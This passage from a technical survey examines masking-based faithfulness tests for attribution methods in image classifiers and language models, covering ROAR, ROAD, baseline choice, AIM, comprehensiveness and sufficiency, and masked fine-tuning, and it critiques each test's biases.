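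ROAR became known for the finding that many popular methods do no better than random rankings. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute much of this to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so strongly negative features stay in the image longest, and these can be highly informative. Suppose a feature adds 1 to a network's raw score for "husky" and 2 to its raw score for "wolf", the only other class. The feature is evidence of a dog-like animal, but it lowers the probability of "husky" and so gets a negative attribution score for that class. If it remains after the other evidence is removed, a new network can learn to recognise huskies from it.

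One remedy is to rank features by the size of their scores, ignoring the signs. Another is to keep the top features and mask the rest before retraining, which tests whether the method found useful features without requiring it to find all of them. Cai and colleagues also reduce computation by retraining only the network's last layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster. It also leaves most of the original model in place, so the score reflects that model more closely.

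Cai and colleagues reproduced ROAR's finding on three image datasets with 90% of the features masked. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random under ROAR, and their order changed between datasets. When Cai and colleagues kept the top features instead, Integrated Gradients came first every time. They took this as support for their procedure because they had expected, on theoretical grounds, that Integrated Gradients would win. But this reasoning assumes the answer the test is supposed to provide. Integrated Gradients also used the same baseline as the masking, which gave it an advantage over the two methods that have no baseline.

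In a larger test, the score was the area between two accuracy curves, one from masking the least relevant features first and one from masking the most relevant first. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on a transformer, where its curves were almost indistinguishable from random ones. One explanation the paper offers is that contributions can cancel along the straight path from the baseline to the input. For $(x_1-x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, the slope with respect to each feature is zero all along the path, so both features score zero.

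### Interpolation instead of retraining

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed how the shape of a mask can give away the class. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image, and let $I$ be mutual information. The information that a retrained network can use is

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

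The first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third offsets the second, but it is zero if the mask can be identified from the image, as it can when every masked pixel has a colour reserved for masking.

Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and both are equally common. A good attribution marks the object, so the mask covers the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The remaining pixels add nothing once the mask is known, so the first term is zero. The second term is one bit, which is enough to determine the class. The retrained model's accuracy therefore stays at 100%, which gives the good attribution the worst possible score.

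Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes it hard to tell which pixels were masked. It replaces each masked pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Where the neighbours are masked too, it solves for all the missing values together. Rong and colleagues report that filling pixels this way lets them skip retraining without significantly changing the results, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

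A pixel filled in from its neighbours still carries some of their information. Interpolation can therefore restore most of what is removed when an attribution marks scattered single pixels, but much less when it marks a whole region. This may be one reason for the persistent blurriness bias that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports in both ROAR and ROAD. A method could improve its score by smoothing its maps, without describing the model any better.

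### How the baseline reorders the methods

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much deletion scores depend on the baseline, which is what replaces the masked pixels. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 and computed deletion scores on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The baselines included noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and versions of the image that kept only some of its frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one baseline to another, so someone may be able to make a particular method win by choosing a baseline that favours it. The deletion ranking was just as unstable for a vision transformer.

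They show that this happens even in a linear model. With a baseline of zero, masking feature $i$ lowers the output by $w_ix_i$, so the best deletion order sorts the features by gradient times input. If masking instead adds random noise to the feature, the average change depends only on the weight $w_i$ and the average noise, not on the feature's value, so they conclude that sorting by the plain gradient is best.

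The proposition as stated has a sign error. Its noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each feature by one half on average, and the output stays lowest if the smallest weights go first. The conclusion holds for noise that lowers the features. For the linear function used above, $3x_1+2x_2+x_3$ at $(1,2,5)$, the average deletion curves are:

| Mask | Ordered by gradient times input | Ordered by gradient |
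|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 7, 3, 0 (mean 3.3) | 9, 5, 0 (mean 4.7) |
| Noise that lowers each feature by ½ on average | 11.5, 10.5, 9 (mean 10.3) | 10.5, 9.5, 9 (mean 9.7) |

Both masks correctly show what the model does when they are applied, but one removes a feature's whole value and the other changes each feature by the same amount.

Picard and colleagues compared insertion rankings across 11 baselines, using 14,000 explanations, and found much less reordering than for deletion. But on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were strongly out-of-distribution, as measured by the distance between an image's activations in the network and those of the nearest training image. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of its score came from images close to normal. Insertion starts from an image that consists entirely of the baseline, so it gives higher scores to methods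 that bring the image close to the training data in a few steps. The rankings may agree because this happens with every baseline, whether or not the first pixels restored are the ones the network relies on in the full photograph.

Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a stable alternative to either score alone. Picard and colleagues tested this with 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines, and found that the ranking of methods still changed with the baseline. They suggest that earlier tests looked stable because those tests used baselines that removed little information. In their own comparison, the common baselines that removed more information also produced stranger images.

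The results of Gevaert and colleagues seem to conflict with this. On ImageNet, they found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between deletion scores computed with a constant colour, with blurring and with random values, and concluded that different masks give largely redundant information. However, they calculated the correlations within each attribution method and then averaged them. A high correlation therefore means that a method does well on the same images under both masks, but the ranking of the methods can still change. They also stopped at 15% of the pixels, before most of the damage from masking occurs.

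### Random attributions as a check on the mask

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, propose a different replacement for masked values and two tests for comparing it with others. AIM (adversarial information masking) first creates an adversarial copy of the input by making small changes to all the features, which together reduce the model's accuracy to about chance. To mask a feature, it copies that feature's value from the adversarial version. The changes are too small to produce black squares, and little useful information should remain because they are chosen to damage the prediction.

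Hsieh and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap between the two removal orders. If $A^M_k$ and $A^L_k$ are the model's accuracies at step $k$ of MoRF and LeRF, $A_0$ is the original accuracy and $A_{\text{all}}$ is the accuracy with everything masked, the gap is

$$\text{ABC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{A^L_k-A^M_k}{A_0-A_{\text{all}}}$$

Random scores contain no information about the model, so their gap should be zero. Hsieh and colleagues treat a larger gap as a sign that the mask is biased. They tested AIM, zeros and a form of ROAD's interpolation as masks on images, sound and EEG recordings. The average gap for random scores was never above 0.003 with AIM, but it reached 0.088 with interpolation on spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time, and 0.126 with zeros on time windows of EEG.

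This test is weaker than it looks because it cannot detect a bias that affects both removal orders equally. The reverse of a random ranking is also random, so when features are masked individually, MoRF and LeRF remove equally random sets, and the expected gap is zero for any mask. A nonzero gap can come from a small sample or from the way the procedure groups features. On images, masking with zeros passed this test with a gap of −0.001, even though blacking out random patches makes ResNet-50 classify images as crosswords.

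The choice of mask often changed which attribution method had the best results:

| Data | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound waveforms | Gradient (absolute) | Integrated Gradients (absolute) | Integrated Gradients (absolute) |
| Spectrograms | SmoothGrad (absolute) | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG channels | SmoothGrad squared | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
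| EEG time windows | SmoothGrad squared | Gradient times input (absolute) | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG frequencies | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

"Absolute" means the ranking ignores the signs of the scores. The change for images means little, since the gaps under AIM were 0.538 for SmoothGrad-CAM++ and 0.533 for Grad-CAM, and both varied by about 0.1 between datasets and networks. The change was much larger for spectrograms, where the plain gradient had the largest gap under interpolation, 0.657, but a gap of 0.003 under AIM, about the same as for random scores.

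The linear case helps to explain this. An adversarial change moves each feature in the direction that lowers the model's output. If every feature moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, masking feature $i$ lowers the output by $\epsilon|w_i|$, so the best order ranks features by the absolute gradient. A signed gradient ranks large negative weights last, but masking those features does as much damage as masking the ones with large positive weights, so MoRF and LeRF give similar curves. AIM therefore favours absolute gradients for the same kind of reason that masking with zeros favours gradient times input. The methods that score best under AIM for sound and for two of the three kinds of EEG feature fit this pattern, although the networks are not linear.

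### Why consistency is not validity

In the second test, Hsieh and colleagues ranked the attribution methods once by MoRF and once by LeRF, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used 48 settings, each combining a dataset, a network and a kind of feature. Agreement was highest with AIM in 30 settings, with interpolation in 10 and with zeros in 8. On ImageNet, interpolation gave the highest agreement for all three networks, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.82. Zeros gave negative correlations there, so methods that ranked well by MoRF tended to rank badly by LeRF.

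*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) uses two terms from psychological testing to clarify what such results can prove. A test is reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. A valid test must be reliable, but a reliable test can be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms. Hsieh and colleagues also caution that consistent results may not be valid, and give the example of interpolation that leaves so much information in the image that the rankings hardly change.

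MoRF and LeRF may not need to agree to be valid. MoRF mainly tests the top of a ranking and LeRF the bottom, and a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. When features interact, as in $2a+3bc$, the best deletion order can also differ from the best insertion order, which is the best LeRF order reversed, so a score that made the two tests agree on this function would hide a real difference.

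The same caution applies to consistency across images. Fresz and colleagues treat each image as a judge who ranks the attribution methods, and measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so $\alpha$ is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Gevaert and colleagues found low values for most removal scores, so choosing a method from a few images is risky. The low values do not by themselves show that the scores are flawed, since different methods may really be better for different images.

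### Training a network to maximise the score

If deletion and insertion curves measure faithfulness, attributions can be optimized for the best possible curve. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this with Ra-NEM, a method that trains a second network to produce attributions for a model whose weights stay fixed. Each training step keeps the $k$ top-scoring pixels, for a random $k$, fills in the rest, and adjusts the second network to increase the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. The average of that probability over all values of $k$ is the insertion score. After training, an explanation takes about 0.004 seconds, compared with almost 13 seconds for RISE, a method that tries many random masks.

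The mathematical justification assumes that the best feature sets are nested. Let $T_n$ be the set of $n$ features that keeps the output highest. If

$$T_1\subset T_2\subset\dots\subset T_d$$

then a single ranking contains the best set of every size, and maximising the area under the insertion curve finds it. Additive models satisfy this condition, but $2a+3bc$ does not. Møller and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic for many models. They reply that the method still learns rankings that work well across different sizes, and that anyone who presents a single map of importance implicitly makes the same assumption. This is a fair point about single maps, but without nesting, the ranking with the largest area is a compromise that misses the best set of at least one size.

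In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for the gradient. Ra-NEM came first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG16, an older CNN, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. It can fall short of the best score because it predicts each attribution in one pass, without trying masks on the image it explains.

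To check that the results did not depend on the mask, Møller and colleagues repeated the comparison on one network with three kinds of filling:

| Filling | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The order is the same in every row, though Ra-NEM's lead is much smaller with blurring than with the other two fillings. Ra-NEM was trained with these same three fillings, so the table doesn't show how it would do with an unfamiliar one. Another test counted how many pixels must be set to zero before the predicted class changes, but zero was also one of the fillings used in training.

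A high score shows that Ra-NEM found an order in which masking features has the intended effect on the output, but not that the model uses the features in that order when given the whole image. Ra-NEM gets no reward for distinguishing a pixel that matters in the original photograph from one that makes a masked photograph easier to classify, perhaps because of the outline it helps to form. Its maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights, so they depend on the model and not only on the image, but this could be because they reflect how the model responds to masked images.

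### Agreement among scores and the circularity of masking

According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that several popular faithfulness scores correlate only weakly with one another, and that a method often ranks first on one score and last on another. Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, and also found low correlations between most kinds of score.

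On datasets with larger images, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP did well on some scores, while DeepSHAP and two related methods did well on others. The first two produce coarse maps that mark whole regions and the other three produce fine-grained maps, so the scores may disagree partly because the maps differ in scale. Results also varied with the data. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT and takes more compute. It usually beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images, but it lost on most images of handwritten digits.

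Sarpong and Commey recommend using several scores and reporting where they disagree. This guards against relying on one unusual score, but agreement is weak evidence if all the scores use the same mask, because they may share its errors. Two scores can also disagree when both are correct. In the linear example, the deletion score measures what happens when features go to zero, while infidelity measures how well the attributions predict changes of any size.

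Judging masking methods by masking is also circular. If a deletion curve uses the same baseline as leave-one-out, removing the feature that leave-one-out ranks first produces the largest possible first drop by definition, for any model. If black squares make a network predict "crossword", they do so in both the attribution and the test, so the attribution scores well for recording that effect. Using a different baseline for the test avoids this circularity, but a low score may then only mean that the two baselines measure different things. Comparing masks by how well they rank attribution methods has the same problem, since it requires already knowing the right ranking.

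A non-circular check needs a test that doesn't rely on masking. Fresz and colleagues arrange four photographs in a grid, two of them from the target class, and check whether positive scores fall on those two. This assumes the network finds its evidence for a class in the pictures of that class. Planted features can also provide a reference, and Hsieh and colleagues name them as a next step for AIM. Results on planted features may not carry over to ordinary data, however. Li and colleagues added numbers as watermarks to CIFAR-100 photographs and wrote a dummy method that marks the place where the watermark goes. ROAD ranked the dummy first on the watermarked images and last on the original ones.

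## Masking words and tokens in language models

Text offers more ways to remove a feature than images do, because one can either leave a gap in a sentence or close it up. Suppose the word to remove is "beautiful" in a fragment of a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words":

| Kind of removal | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "The images and solemn words" |
| Mask or unknown-word token | A special token where "beautiful" was |
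| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros where the word's embedding was |
| Attention masking | The original text, but the rest of the network can't read that word |
| Plausible replacement | "The striking images and solemn words", or an average over several such sentences |

Deleting a word, replacing it with a mask token, or substituting a plausible word can each distort the result. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning. Models such as BERT are pretrained to predict masked words, so they have been trained on the mask token, but models that predict one token after another usually haven't. A plausible replacement may restore the information it should remove, as when "lovely" replaces "beautiful".

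Researchers have not settled on a standard replacement for masked tokens. *DMDIntel* (2026) used whitespace characters, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) the padding token, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) zero vectors, and *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) the end-of-text token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations substitute a token instead of deleting one to keep the text's length stable.

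### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most common scores for text come from ERASER, a benchmark of 2020. Let $x$ be the full text, $e$ the words that an explanation highlights, and $p$ the probability of the class that the model predicts for $x$. Then

$$\text{Comp}=p(x)-p(x\text{ without }e),\qquad \text{Suff}=p(x)-p(e)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high because removing the important words should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low because the important words alone should support the prediction, though some papers reverse its sign. Comprehensiveness corresponds to a single point on a deletion curve, and sufficiency to a single point on an insertion curve.

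*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates comprehensiveness with the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the full text and 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave 0.6, sufficiency would be 0.7 minus 0.6, or 0.1.

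Both scores depend on how the model treats fragments of text, which a developer can change without affecting its predictions on full texts. Hsia and colleagues added a detector to a classifier that recognised whether an input was a full review, only the highlighted words, or only the rest. Full reviews went to the original model, so performance on them stayed the same. The system assigned the predicted class complete confidence when given only the highlighted words and none when given only the rest. With randomly chosen highlights, this raised comprehensiveness on film reviews from 0.01 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME's highlights on the unmodified classifier. They also inflated the scores of EVAL-X, the separate predictor trained on random masks, with a simple method that encodes the label in the selected words.

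### Similar classifiers with different scores

Ordinary models can also differ in how they treat fragments, without anyone intending it. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked the fragment about beautiful images word by word, in the order given by Integrated Gradients. The probability of "positive" fell from 99.1% to 71.7% after they replaced "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with the unknown-word token, then rose to 94.8% when only "words" was left. When they deleted the same three words instead, it fell only to 88.0%. The comprehensiveness of these three words is therefore 27.4 percentage points with replacement and 11.1 with deletion. The lowest-ranked word, "words", has a sufficiency of only 4.3 points, which is close to perfect. The classifier seems to favour "positive" when little of the input is left.

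Crothers and colleagues compared classifiers by masking words until the prediction changed. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of words masked at that point, so it is high when masking a few words changes the prediction. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with improved training, on four datasets. All figures are percentages, and F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for classes of unequal size.

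| Dataset | F1 (BERT, RoBERTa) | Fidelity (BERT, RoBERTa) | Prediction never changed (BERT, RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.0, 92.0 | 49.1, 45.5 | 35.0, 35.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 90.3, 90.7 | 30.4, 11.8 | 9.0, 86.0 |
| Civil Comments | 83.6, 83.0 | 10.3, 5.0 | 88.0, 94.0 |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0, 74.6 | 67.8, 72.2 | 5.5, 14.0 |

On the Wikipedia comments, where the task is to detect toxic language, BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment hardly ever makes it toxic, so RoBERTa is often correct when its prediction stays the same. BERT's prediction changed for 91% of the sample, so it must have classified many harmless comments as toxic once enough words were missing, and these errors raised its fidelity score.

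Crothers and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of the masked texts. As they masked more words, the average representation moved further from that of the original dataset, and the representations became more alike. Film reviews averaged about 12 tokens, and masking two of them produced representations far from the training data in a two-dimensional projection. Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens, so each mask had less effect, but changing the prediction required masking more tokens, on average 70% for BERT and 88% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's representations of these comments also moved less than BERT's, which may explain its more stable predictions.

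Masking can also resemble an adversarial attack, a small edit designed to make a model fail. BERT changed its label for a headline about a "recall vote" in Venezuela from world news to business news when an attack replaced "vote" with "election", and also when "vote" was masked. A model that resists such edits gets a lower fidelity score. Training on adversarial examples had no consistent effect on fidelity. BERT's score on ordinary Civil Comments texts rose from 10.3% to between 32.1% and 80.5%, depending on the attack used in training, but its score on film reviews barely changed.

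Crothers and colleagues conclude that "sensitivity to iterative masking" would be a better name for what such scores measure. They advise against using the scores to decide which of two models is more interpretable, as earlier work had done with BERT and RoBERTa, but still consider them meaningful for comparing explanations of one model. That comparison is safer because both explanations are tested on the same model, but an explanation can still score higher by selecting words whose masks disrupt the model's output, even if the model doesn't rely on those words.

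### Choosing a replacement and training on it

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that unfamiliar inputs are a problem because the size of a drop in confidence may depend on things that people don't expect an explanation to reflect. They don't dispute that, for a fixed model, replacing the words caused the drop. For example, suppose a classifier is trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Every leave-one-out score compares the output for a word with the output for the mask token, which never occurred in training. The output for the mask token therefore depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, and so does every score.

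They compared the five kinds of removal by taking out 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measuring how much accuracy fell. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, each trained with ten random seeds on film reviews and on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and attention masking. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. Plausible replacements produce the most natural text, but accuracy with them was often more than 10 points lower than with the best method. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar the altered text is to the model, since a natural replacement can add misleading evidence.

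Hase and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training text with at least half of its words removed at random. It lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. The explanations often scored worse afterwards. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the best comprehensiveness found by trying random sets of words fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues explain that fragments that push the confidence to one extreme are easier to find in an ordinary model. A high score may therefore reflect a weakness of the model.

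They also searched for good sets of words directly. Parallel Local Search starts from ten random sets, repeatedly tries small changes to each, and keeps those that improve the score. With a limit of about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, the results for models with Counterfactual Training were:

| Method | SNLI sufficiency (lower is better) | SNLI comprehensiveness | BoolQ sufficiency (lower is better) | BoolQ comprehensiveness |
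|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 32.9 | 43.2 | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| LIME | 27.1 | 75.3 | −1.6 | 36.3 |
| Random search | 15.4 | 84.6 | −2.5 | 31.6 |
| Parallel Local Search | 14.2 | 86.2 | −3.5 | 47.8 |

A negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with only the selected words than with the whole text. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so searching is a better way to find a sufficient set of words than taking the top of a ranking. The search also runs separately for each number of words, so the best pair can leave out the best single word, which a ranking doesn't allow. But like Ra-NEM, the search optimises the same scores used to evaluate it.

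### Building the test into the model

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed a similar idea into a way to measure faithfulness on the model people use, whereas ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained substitute. They use masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, it picks a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on unmasked text.

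With every token masked, a model can see only the length of the text, so it should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, but models with masked fine-tuning didn't. A statistical test also compared the models' internal activations on texts masked by each attribution method with those on held-out texts masked at random, since the methods' masks could be more unusual than random ones. The masked texts consistently passed only after masked fine-tuning. Passing means that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove that the texts are in-distribution.

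To score an attribution, the procedure masks the top-ranked tokens, recalculates the attribution for the remaining tokens, and repeats until none are left. Recalculating matters when words are redundant. The score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. On film reviews, the score was 12.2 for the size of the gradient, 31.8 for Integrated Gradients and 51.6 for leave-one-out. Ignoring the signs of the leave-one-out scores reduced 51.6 to 16.6, so the treatment of signs made as much difference as the choice of method. On a reasoning task called bAbI-2, leave-one-out scored 40.2 and Integrated Gradients 40.3.

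Leave-one-out has an advantage in this test because both use the same mask token. Madsen and colleagues expected masking-based methods to benefit from a model that supports masking, but they did not measure faithfulness without masked fine-tuning, since they consider such measurements invalid.

Masked fine-tuning also changes what a score means. A model trained to predict labels from random subsets of words learns to estimate the probability of the label given those words, as conditional filling does. If two words carry the same information, the model learns to use whichever one remains. This makes its output for a masked text meaningful, but the scores describe a model trained on texts with missing words, and they apply to a deployed system only if that system had the same training.

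### Models that generate text

RoBERTa was trained with a mask token, but most current language models are trained to predict the next token and have no equivalent. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore had a second language model, the editor, replace the important words. They masked the 10% of tokens ranked most important and asked the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fitted a different label. If the prediction didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to half of the text. By this test, the best attribution is the one that needs the fewest changes to the text to change the prediction.

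They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google: one fine-tuned for each task, and one trained only to follow instructions. A text counted as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. When the size of the gradient chose the words to replace in film reviews, the shares of such texts were:

| Replacement | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
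|---|---|---|
| Three editor models | 0.4% to 1.1% | 1.4% to 8.3% |
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Attention masking | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6% | 97.5% |

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at detecting unusual text, so the low figures for the fine-tuned model are only partial evidence that it handled the masked texts sensibly.

For the fine-tuned model on film reviews, with the smallest editor, changing the output required editing 33.5% of the tokens when the gradient ranked them and 35.5% with leave-one-out. Kernel SHAP required 44.1% and Integrated Gradients 45.7%, about the same as the 44.6% for randomly chosen words. Integrated Gradients used only five steps here, far fewer than its inventors recommend, which may have worsened its result. For the instruction-tuned model, leave-one-out did best on SST-2 and gradient times input did best on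 longer reviews, but on news articles no method consistently beat random choice. Rankings agreed across the three editors, but this is weak support because all three had the same kind of training. The test also measures only which words someone would have to rewrite to change the output, and an editor can change it by inserting strong new evidence where the original word mattered little.

In January 2026, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, corrected a different flaw, in scores called Soft-NS and Soft-NC. These tests treat each word's attribution as a probability between 0 and 1. The sufficiency version keeps each word with that probability and sets its embedding to zero otherwise. The comprehensiveness version removes words with that probability. If $D_{\text{keep}}$ and $D_{\text{drop}}$ are the resulting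 changes in the model's next-token probabilities, and $D_0$ is the change when every embedding is zero, then

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\max\Bigl(0,\,1-\frac{D_{\text{keep}}}{D_0}\Bigr),\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{D_{\text{drop}}}{D_0}$$

Higher scores are better on both measures, but a method can raise its sufficiency score just by giving every word a higher attribution, which keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while three common gradient methods kept about 20. The random attributions scored 0.132 on sufficiency, compared with 0.09 for the gradient methods.

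Huang and Chan raise a method's attributions to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the new average equals a target $\pi$. For example, attributions of 0.81 and 0.01 average 0.41, while their square roots, 0.9 and 0.1, average 0.5. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. The score is the area under the curve as $\pi$ goes from 0.05 to 0.95. The table gives averages over five datasets for two sizes of Llama. Value Zeroing sets the representation of one token at a time to zero. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients and attention.

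| Method | 8B, sufficiency | 8B, comprehensiveness | 70B, sufficiency | 70B, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.510 | 0.377 |

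Grad-ELLM has the best comprehensiveness for both models, but its lead on the 8B model depends on BoolQ, where scores are several times larger than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, it falls to fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also used these same scores to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model, which favours their method.

On comprehensiveness, random attributions beat attention and Value Zeroing on the 8B model, and DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on the 70B model. In general, the methods outperformed random attributions only when $\pi$ was above about one half. Huang and Chan suggest that the tasks may require a lot of context, or that the methods may misorder the top words. Zeroing most of the embeddings may also make the input so strange that it hardly matters which words remain. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution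 (HETA)* (April 2026) still relies partly on the uncontrolled scores, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, to rank its new method first.

### Reasoning models and access to weights

Long answers raise a further problem, because a model may write something different each time its prompt changes. Liang and colleagues hold the original response $y$ fixed and measure how probable it remains after they mask part of the prompt $x$:

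$$F(x;y)=\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The test leaves this part unchanged, so it can understate how much later tokens depend on the prompt. If the reasoning has already copied a number from the prompt, the final answer can remain probable even when that number is masked in the prompt.

DeltaTrace divides the change in $F$ among the masked tokens. Liang and colleagues compared it with six other methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, using Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning. DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on ten tasks. On mathematics problems it scored 0.232 and the next best method 0.349 (lower is better), but it did worse than that method when the prompt asked for eight items at once. The deletion test favors DeltaTrace because DeltaTrace computes how masking affects the response.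 Tasks with facts hidden among distracting text give better evidence because they can be scored without masking, although the scoring assumes that the model used those facts. On these tasks, the tokens DeltaTrace scored highest included 6 to 24 percentage points more of the hidden facts than the tokens its closest competitor scored highest.

Another approach is to train a text-generating model with masks from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, which learns to reconstruct masked tokens during pretraining. The model therefore learns to treat the mask token as a sign of missing information, and the token serves as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Training includes only the two ends of the path from mask to word, although the paper describes the path itself as one the model was trained on. An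 embedding halfway along it is still unfamiliar to the model. Leave-one-out with the mask token avoids this problem.

Which of these tests someone can run depends on their access to the model:

| Access | Tests it allows |
|---|---|
| Send text and read the reply | Delete or rewrite words and see whether the answer changes |
| Get probabilities for a chosen response | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves |
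| Use the weights | Zero embeddings, attention masking, Huang and Chan's scores |
| Train the model | Counterfactual Training, masked fine-tuning |

Computing an attribution may need more access to the model than testing it, since gradients and DeltaTrace require the weights. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses only text. It removes sentences from the input, generates a new reply, and has another model judge whether the reply still supports the original statement. This test limits how high comprehensiveness can go, because a model can often produce the same statement from memory. The tests that give more detail have mostly used open-weight models, the largest here being Llama-3.1-70B, and their rankings may not hold for stronger closed models.

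## Trials of remedies for masking

Researchers have tried to reduce the errors masking causes by changing the model's training, architecture or output, or the value that replaces a hidden feature. These remedies differ in how much effort they take, how much access to the model they require, and whether the resulting scores still describe the model people use.

| What changes | Remedy | Main cost | Access needed | Is the explained model the deployed one? |
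|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Filling by a generative model | Running the generator for every masked input | Outputs | Yes |
| Replacement value | A baseline optimised for the model | One optimisation per model | Weights | Yes |
| Replacement value | Averaging over random baselines | Several paths per explanation | Gradients | Yes |
| Training | Fine-tuning on random masks | One training run | Weights and training data | Only if the fine-tuned model is deployed |
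| Architecture | Dropping tokens, ignoring masked regions | Engineering for each architecture | The model's code | Yes, if the deployed model can do this |
| Output | Correcting the class scores | Seconds, once the outputs are available | Class scores for full and masked inputs | The same weights, with a different output |

### Filling the gap with realistic content

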